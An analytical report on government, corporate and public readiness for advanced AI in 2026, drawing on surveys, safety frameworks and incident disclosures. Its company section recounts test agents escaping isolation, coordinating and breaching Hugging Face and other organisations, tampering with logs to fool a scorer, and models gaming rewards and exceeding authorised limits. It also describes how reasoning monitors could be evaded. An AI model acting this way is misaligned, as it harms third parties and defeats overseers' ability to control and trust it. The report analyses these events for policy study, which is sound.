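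Much of the experts' low rating of governments' readiness for AI seems to reflect a low opinion of governments in general. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that only 13% of the experts think authorities are well prepared for climate change, although governments have spent decades negotiating treaties and setting targets for it. The 9% for AI is only four percentage points lower, though it is the joint lowest figure in the 2026 survey, alongside social fragmentation. In 2025, only 19% had full confidence in public authorities' ability to manage future crises of any kind. The experts still want governments to act, and the remedies they considered most useful were stronger regulation, chosen by 40%, and better frameworks for managing risk, chosen by 36%.

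### Scientific panels

Two international panels have reviewed the research and reached similar conclusions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the UN (2026), the panel warns in the preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

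The UN panel also says that conclusive evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to use, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma." Even a regulator with good staff and strong legal powers would have to rely on thin statistics and tests that may mislead. Money and new laws can close some of the gap in state capacity, but part of it will remain until the science improves.

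Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said that AI benefits places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere it can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others built. On this view, weak states are less ready both to benefit from AI and to limit its harm.

Each panel publishes a joint text, so readers can't tell how many contributors would have described governments' abilities more favourably. The strongest language in the UN's announcement comes from named people rather than the whole panel, and the other members may not all agree with it. The UN panel's other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said humanity would fail to realise AI's promised gains if the world stays on its current course.

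The UN panel's independence is also open to question. The UN calls the panel independent of any government, company or institution because its members serve in a personal capacity. They don't take instructions, but they still have the interests and loyalties that come with their jobs. The UN also has a stake in the outcome, because it hosts the global talks on AI governance where governments received the findings a few days later. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, used the launch to urge leaders to act together without delay. Gill described the findings as "independently verified", but he seems to have meant that the panel had verified them itself.

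The panel's members come from every region, so they are less likely than a national committee to share one government's interests. The report is public, so critics can check its claims against the research. The UN has an interest in global talks, which gives readers more reason to be careful with the panel's recommendations about cooperation than with its account of what AI systems can do.

### The case that governments are ready enough

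Few people argue that governments are fully prepared. Dissenters argue instead that slow adoption of AI is the more serious failure, that the technology is less formidable than others suppose, or that existing regulators can handle it.

The US Department of Defense argued in its January 2026 AI strategy that adopting AI too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. President Trump's executive orders have likewise favoured removing barriers over adding restrictions. Some of the practitioners who answered questions from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agree. One wrote that leadership "has focused too much on the risk" and that this limits innovation. Another blamed a culture that mistakes caution for control. About a quarter of the answers on what holds back military AI cited slow and outdated procurement.

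This view is more common than the headline results suggest. 29% of the practitioners leaned towards speed over safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 38% wanted the two balanced. There is also a defensive argument for speed. If attackers use AI to find flaws in software within hours, a government that takes three years to buy its own tools will be vulnerable however carefully it regulates. An army also needs to experiment with AI to learn how the technology fails.

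But people who hold this view also think governments are unprepared. Although they disagree with the majority about what governments should prepare for, some of the same reforms would serve both sides. For example, officials who can test AI systems can approve good ones sooner and reject bad ones.

Other dissenters doubt the technology. One practitioner complained that AI companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security settings. Others said that companies bend the definition of AGI to attract investment, and that the concept is useless for making policy. If AI is less capable than its makers claim, institutions have more time to adapt. The doubters have a point about marketing, and officials who can't check a vendor's claims may overrate a product as easily as they underrate it. But unreliable systems can still be dangerous, and an unreliable agent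 with access to a payment system or a weapon needs more supervision than a reliable one.

The most direct challenge to the majority view is the argument that existing regulators can cope. Bank supervisors and medical regulators know their industries and already have powers to inspect and punish. Laws against fraud and unsafe products apply whether or not software made the decision. Building on this base has some support. Among the practitioners who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 31% preferred standards set sector by sector, 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, and 36% favoured a mixture. However, those who preferred sector standards may still think today's regulators are unready, and 93% of the whole group wanted a regulatory standard of some kind.

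Events since the survey give this argument some support. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had been involved in a security breach at another company. Within two weeks, a group of state attorneys general had instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and leading members of a House subcommittee had requested a briefing. Neither action required a new law on AI. But both came after the breach, and preserving records does more to help investigate an attack than to prevent one.

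A related argument is that it is too early for detailed rules. The International AI Safety Report partly agrees, because the other half of its evidence dilemma is that acting early may entrench measures that don't work. This risk could even be a reason to welcome the fragmented governance that the CFR's respondents expect. If countries try different rules, they can learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a single global framework could impose the same mistake on everyone.

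Whether existing regulators can cope depends mainly on whether serious harms arrive slowly and visibly enough for them to learn from the first cases. Harms from fraud and faulty products probably will. Courts and regulators have dealt with both for generations, and an early mistake is usually recoverable. Loss of control could be different, because there might be no small early case to learn from. The practitioners were evenly divided on this point, with 39% confident that reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level abilities in all fields and 39% sceptical. The belief that existing regulators can cope is therefore quite reasonable for the more common harms but much less well supported for the rarest and worst.

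### Is the agreement independent evidence?

Agreement among several groups is more convincing if they reached their views independently, which these groups did only in part. The CFR and the Institute for Security and Technology both opened their surveys on 30 April 2026, and AXA opened its survey two weeks later, so all the respondents were following the same news. The two think tanks drew heavily on the American foreign-policy and security community, and some people may have answered both surveys. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is the first-named author of the International AI Safety Report, so the panel's document and that report are not entirely independent either.

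A simple formula shows how much shared influences can matter. Suppose that every respondent's answer contains an error, and that any two respondents' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* such answers is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 111 practitioners would be worth about nine independent people. The 237 foreign-policy experts who finished the survey would be worth nearly ten, and so would AXA's 4,345 experts. However many people answer, the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is ten in this case, so a large sample would give little protection against a shared impression. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it could easily reach 0.1 among people who read the same articles and work in the same professions.

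Specific answers are more likely than general ones to reflect direct experience. Someone repeating a general impression would probably say that governments are slow and unprepared, and would say much the same about other problems. AXA's results fit this pattern, since its experts have little more confidence in governments on climate change. The CFR's 5% isn't much more specific, because it concerns all countries at once and a date nine years away. Practitioners who complain that their own agencies can't test an AI system before using it are probably describing something they have seen at work.

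The World Internet Conference's 24-country assessment, in which a mainly Chinese team graded public documents, found technical testing less developed than laws and institutions. American officials, drawing on experience, described the same weakness in their own government. The two groups have different methods and loyalties, and neither has an obvious reason to copy the other. The shortage of independent testing is therefore the best-supported of all these criticisms, and much better supported than any single percentage for how ready governments are.

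## Are companies prepared for the AI they build and use?

Governments that can't test advanced AI themselves depend on the companies that build it. The leading developers have published rules for handling dangerous models, and they have the staff and computing power to test them. But in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, and neither company noticed at the time. Both later paused some of their training.

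### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer first sets a threshold by describing a dangerous capability precisely enough to test for it, then tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does and tightening the security around it. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

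OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, so the company's own managers judge how much risk is acceptable.

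OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, for the model's cybersecurity abilities. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

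Further tests took about three weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a set of known software flaws, but the testers worried that it had seen the answers in training. So they built a second set from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

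The safeguards had to guard against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity, to prevent unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

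OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its decision to release at the same time. It judged the safeguards sufficient, limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and began the wider release two days later.

The company followed its own steps in the right order and accepted costs and delays. But it also set the threshold, ran the evaluations, judged the results and stood to profit from the release. The refusal figure shows how much room for judgement there was. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, they would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI has other layers of defence, including filters and closer scrutiny of high-risk accounts, so the real danger should be much lower. Outsiders would need to test all the layers together to know how much lower.

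### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stops alone, AI development is left to less careful ones. It says it would prefer an industry-wide pause that outsiders can verify.

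The new policy relies more on published goals and risk assessments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company's 186-page August risk report revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Such reports disclose more than most companies do, but they don't commit Anthropic to stopping.

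Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticizes companies for retreating from their promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments, and it fears that these changes will push other developers to lower their standards.

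The central question is whether one company's pause makes anyone safer. Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would not stop others from developing dangerous models. But it would prevent accidents with Anthropic's own models, and the incidents of 2026 were accidents of this kind. An exception for close competition also applies when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

### The attack on Hugging Face

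In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models it rates Critical, so it didn't require them for Sol.

OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and were not allowed to communicate with one another. Both restrictions failed, and the agents got online, shared what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had communicated and 700 that took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent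 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack peaked.

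OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' activity caused an outage in early July. The security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed, because the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The company admits that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

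OpenAI therefore had a problem with escalation as well as isolation. Some staff saw the warning signs, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. The company has since strengthened its isolation and now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It is also revising its response plan to specify who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

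### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had not forced their way out of the test environment. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the connection open.

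Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found all three cases by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything either. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company would ever have found the incidents with its own systems.

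The criticism is fair, because rare events are easy to miss. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

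Anthropic also became less confident that the problem was mainly operational. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

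The three models behaved differently, which gives some grounds for hope. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after writing in its reasoning that a target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models are safer, as Anthropic itself cautions.

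Anthropic has since added an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations also test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has asked them to check before every test that the model is isolated, tell it exactly what it may attack and monitor it in real time.

Disclosure took longer in Australia. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. A government can't warn other agencies or look for further damage until it knows about an incident, so the Medicare case is a strong argument for setting a legal deadline to report such incidents.

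### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after the July incidents. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside partners' tests of its models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. It then paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026).

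Anthropic had already interrupted its training twice that year. In February, it discarded three days of work on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its tasks to earn rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. These interruptions suggest that a company can pause for safety as part of its normal work, even after weakening its formal promise to pause.

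OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and more configuration errors, some of which allowed them to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

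The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling the release of a finished model costs more than delaying a training run, so it is better evidence that safety tests can affect business decisions.

By December 2026, the main pauses were over. OpenAI had resumed training without internet access for its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, though it was still reviewing some high-risk environments.

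### Did the controls fail or work?

These events may show that the companies' controls failed, or that the companies detect problems and respond to them. One reason to see failure is that outsiders had to find the problem. Hugging Face discovered its own intrusion, and Anthropic looked for similar cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening security, another of its models got online. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

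Defenders of the companies can reply that the incidents happened in tests, which are meant to find dangerous behaviour before release. The models ran without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both companies published detailed accounts and paused work at considerable cost. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. In September, OpenAI contained the problem itself and stopped a much wider range of work than in July.

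Some of the defence relies on tests OpenAI designed after the event. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using lessons from the same incident, so they had an advantage they won't have against a new kind of failure. The monitors also rely on models writing down their real reasoning. Anthropic found that some of its training had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which could teach them to hide their real reasoning.

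The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. They later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents.

The controls failed to prevent the incidents, and in July they also failed to detect them in time. Pausing worked better, and detection had apparently improved by September. This doesn't show that the companies could handle a model that was trying to hide its actions from the security team, which would be harder. The agents in July did tamper with records of their actions, but METR and Redwood concluded that they were mainly trying to fool their test's automatic scorer.

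### Independent grades

The best-known independent grades for AI developers come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. The grades covered six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company got an A in any category and the graders called the industry's efforts on existential threats "entirely inadequate".

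Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The graders accused the top four companies of "moving the goalposts" on earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a developer can't monitor or switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. The objection is fair for safeguards that only work on a developer's own servers, but testing before release matters even more for open models because the developer can't recall them. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information.

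The institute is a campaigning organisation, and its categories emphasise the risks that concern it most. The grades also cover more than risk readiness. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six categories, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". A reader who cares mainly about loss of control might rank the companies differently from one who cares mainly about military use.

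The index came out on 7 July, just before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak. The graders couldn't have taken account of Anthropic's spring breaches, because Anthropic didn't yet know about them. Like the assessments of governments, the index is better at showing what an institution has published than how it will perform. Anthropic and OpenAI got high grades relative to their competitors, but this didn't guarantee that either could contain its models.

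Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, presents a newer index that instead measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try to trick them. The scores can help a company choose a chatbot, but they would have revealed little about the July incidents, in which the developers had deliberately reduced their models' safeguards and the main problem was containment.

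### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" AI development. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject.

Before July, an outside auditor could have helped by asking, for example, whether OpenAI's monitors covered every test of a model with hacking abilities, or whether anyone at Anthropic had checked that Irregular's test environment was offline. A board committee could also have made sure that warnings reached senior managers.

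But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks embarrassment but not a fine. Illinois, by contrast, has an audit law. All six signatories are American. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are also widely used, have not signed. A competitor outside the accord could gain by avoiding its costs. Anthropic cited the same problem when it weakened its promise to pause.

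### Companies that only use AI

Most companies buy access to advanced models rather than train them. Their main task is to know what the models do in their business and what to do when one fails. In a 2023 survey by the insurer AXA, few of its risk experts thought companies were ready for AI.

Financial firms are among the most closely regulated users of AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34% said they fully understood the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them only partly. Firms often bought their models from outside suppliers, which helps explain their limited understanding.

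Training is also patchy. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, fewer than half of employees had received any training in AI. Only about two in five said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Both surveys took place before AI agents were common in offices, so they are better evidence of how firms supervise chatbots and statistical models than of whether firms can control systems that act by themselves.

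Customers get more protection than the test environments had. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the safeguards on their released products would have prevented their incidents. But OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a company uses an agent to pay suppliers or answer customers, it needs staff who can take over when the agent stops.

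Companies were also victims in the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI tools for defence, detected its intruders within days. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, although the models had used only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Ordinary security measures would probably have helped, and companies can take them without knowing which AI system will attack.

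## Are publics prepared?

Most people have no part in building or regulating advanced AI, but they use it and live with its effects. "Public readiness" can mean that people know what AI does, that they can cope with its effects on work and information, or that they have a say in how it is used. A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose a scammer calls a woman and uses a copy of her son's voice to beg for money. She may know that software can copy voices but have no way to check the call or get the money back. If she and her son have agreed on a password, she can check the call, but she may still have no say in whether companies can sell voice-copying tools without safeguards.

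Most large surveys measure none of these things directly. They cover how people feel about AI and what they expect from it, so their results are better evidence of public mood than of readiness.

### What people know about AI

Most people believe they understand AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. In it, 68% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% said they knew which kinds of products and services use it. So at least 15% said they understood AI but did not say they knew which products and services use it.

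Test results are less flattering. In December 2022, the American polling organisation Pew quizzed about 11,000 US adults on everyday uses of AI, such as filtering spam. Only 30% got all six questions right. The quiz was held before most people had used a chatbot, so scores might be higher today. But recognising a spam filter as AI is much easier than noticing that a chatbot has invented a fact.

The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. In 2025, 31% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Stanford HAI points out that people can only report the AI they notice, and many don't count the systems behind navigation apps and recommendations.

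Training hasn't kept up with use. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 47-country survey, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly but fewer than half had any training in it, so some were using it untrained. People's answers about training are more trustworthy than their ratings of their own understanding, because most people remember whether they took a course. In some poorer countries, however, the online sample contained too many young, urban and educated people. In Nigeria, for example, the survey probably overstates the wider workforce's experience with AI.

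### Experts and the American public

Pew also ran the best-known survey comparing AI experts with the general public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The questions about jobs are relevant to how well people expect to cope, and those about control and regulation are relevant to whether people have a say. The survey did not test respondents' knowledge.

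Pew Research Center sampled the two groups very differently. It recruits its public panel by choosing home addresses at random, and it weights the answers to match the adult population. To find experts, it listed the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from machine learning to ethics, finance and government. It emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on who America's AI experts are.

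| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
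| Regulation not going far enough is a bigger worry than it going too far | 58% | 56% |

The public is less hostile to AI than the top row may suggest. According to Pew Research Center, only 35% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, while 33% expected good and bad in equal measure and 16% weren't sure. The public was most hopeful about medical care, though experts were still 40 percentage points more positive about it.

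The experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections (61% compared with 50%). Most people in both groups, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, lacked confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, so the experts seem to trust the government with AI only slightly more than the public does. The exact figures in the last row come from Communications of the ACM.

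The makeup of the expert sample explains a little of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The total of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

### Has the gap moved?

Nobody seems to have repeated the expert half of Pew's comparison, so we can't tell whether the gap between experts and the public has grown. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* compares newer public figures with expert figures from 2024. In Pew's later survey, 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% in 2024, a difference that could be chance. A second-hand figure suggests a larger change since then. jcbritton's *Growing Public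 Pessimism About AI Contrasts with Expert Optimism* reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Even if that is right, experts may have become more pessimistic too.

Research in Germany confirms that the gap isn't limited to Pew's questions. For *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and his colleagues asked academic AI experts and members of the public to rate 71 short scenarios of what AI might do for likelihood, risk and benefit. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the experts were more optimistic and gave more weight to benefits than to risks. Because the questions differ from Pew's, the results can't show whether the gap has changed over time.

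Publics outside the United States are often more hopeful than Americans. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who felt nervous about those products also rose slightly, to 52%, so many people evidently see more benefits than drawbacks but are still nervous. Opinion is more positive in South-East Asia than in North America and Europe. The gap between experts and the public may therefore be narrower in some countries than in the United States, but measuring it would take a comparable survey of experts in each country.

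### Can people cope?

Many people expect AI to eliminate jobs but don't expect to lose their own. In the Ipsos survey, 67% of Americans thought AI was more likely to eliminate jobs than to create them. Across all the countries surveyed, 56% of respondents thought AI was unlikely to replace their own job within five years, and only 11% thought it very likely. They may be right, since a technology can eliminate many jobs while most workers keep theirs. But people who think their jobs are safe have little reason to save or retrain, so those who turn out to be wrong will be less prepared.

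The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. Respondents disagreed sharply about how generative AI affects their job security, and the social divisions were very similar across countries.

People's expectations about AI are a poor measure of how well they would cope with it. A worried worker with savings and a second trade may be better prepared than an optimistic worker without them. Better measures would include how many workers could live for six months without wages, how quickly people who lose jobs to AI find others, and how often people detect a fake voice or video when they aren't expecting one.

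*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center that asked technology experts how resilient people will be. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the centre invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, researchers and critics, as well as scholars, officials and campaigners. It already knew about half of them from earlier studies, and invitees could pass the link on to others. In all, 386 people answered at least one question, and 251 of them answered the open question in writing.

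Of these experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 56% thought it would by then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. In their summary, Anderson and Rainie stress that 45% expected people to have little or no resilience. A majority (53%) expected people to be somewhat or very resilient, though only 10% chose "very".

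The summary also differs from the detailed results in two places. According to the summary, 33% expected most people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's role in their lives and 31% expected the reverse, but the detailed figures add up to 31% and 32%. The summary also lists 13% of respondents as expecting the larger role in 20 to 30 years, but they chose 10 to 20 years.

### Why volunteers can't stand for all experts

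Anderson and Rainie rightly call their study a non-scientific canvassing. Fewer than one in ten of the people they invited replied, and those with strong opinions are more likely to write an essay about AI.

A small difference in willingness to reply can change a survey's result. Suppose a survey invites 4,000 experts, half of whom are worried about AI. If 12% of the worried experts reply and 6% of the others do, the survey gets 240 replies from worried experts and 120 from the rest, so two-thirds of respondents are worried. Inviting 40,000 experts would give the same wrong result and make it look more precise. Weighting could correct the error only if researchers already knew what share of experts were worried, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

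Pew's expert survey has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It started from a defined list and didn't let people pass the invitation on, but about 87% of those invited didn't take part. Its margin of error, about three percentage points, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that enthusiasts replied more often. Even in Pew's public panel, only about 3% of the people it tries to recruit remain after refusals at every stage. Weighting helps there because census figures show what share of the sample should be older people, graduates and other groups.

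A canvass of volunteers is still a useful source of ideas. Respondents wanted governments to require independent safety audits before developers release a system, to set enforceable limits on what AI may do, and to give people a way to contest decisions made by algorithms. They asked developers to build in pauses where a human supervisor must stop and think. They wanted businesses to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and schools to teach people to notice how technology shapes their choices. Some respondents proposed citizens' assemblies.

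Anderson and Rainie don't count how many people supported each proposal. They write that the vast majority called for a coordinated "resilience infrastructure", but none of the multiple-choice questions in the published results covered one. In the essay question, they asked what actions "must we take right now", which invited people to demand action. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, doubted that institutions could plan for resilience. He argued that societies mostly learn to cope by living with a new technology, and that nobody can plan that process in advance. His argument works best for harms small enough to recover from.

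### Who has a say?

In Pew's surveys, 55% of adults and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. McClain and colleagues found that 75% of the experts thought the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said the same of women's views. Karen González Fernández, a philosopher of AI in Mexico City who took part in the Elon canvass, wrote that ordinary people have very little say in how AI will or won't be used.

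Surveys measure the public's trust in regulators more often than its influence over them. In the Ipsos survey, 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. People may trust a government that never consults them, so high trust doesn't prove that they have a say. Low trust can be sensible when a government lacks the staff to test AI, as many American security practitioners say theirs does.

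The wording of policy questions matters too. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, published in 2026, 58% of people across 21 countries chose advancing "science, medicine, and other fields" through AI over protecting industries through regulation, according to Stanford HAI. The result might have been quite different if the alternative had been protecting patients or children. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer. In a survey across the American states about federal regulation itself, 41% feared it wouldn't go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure.

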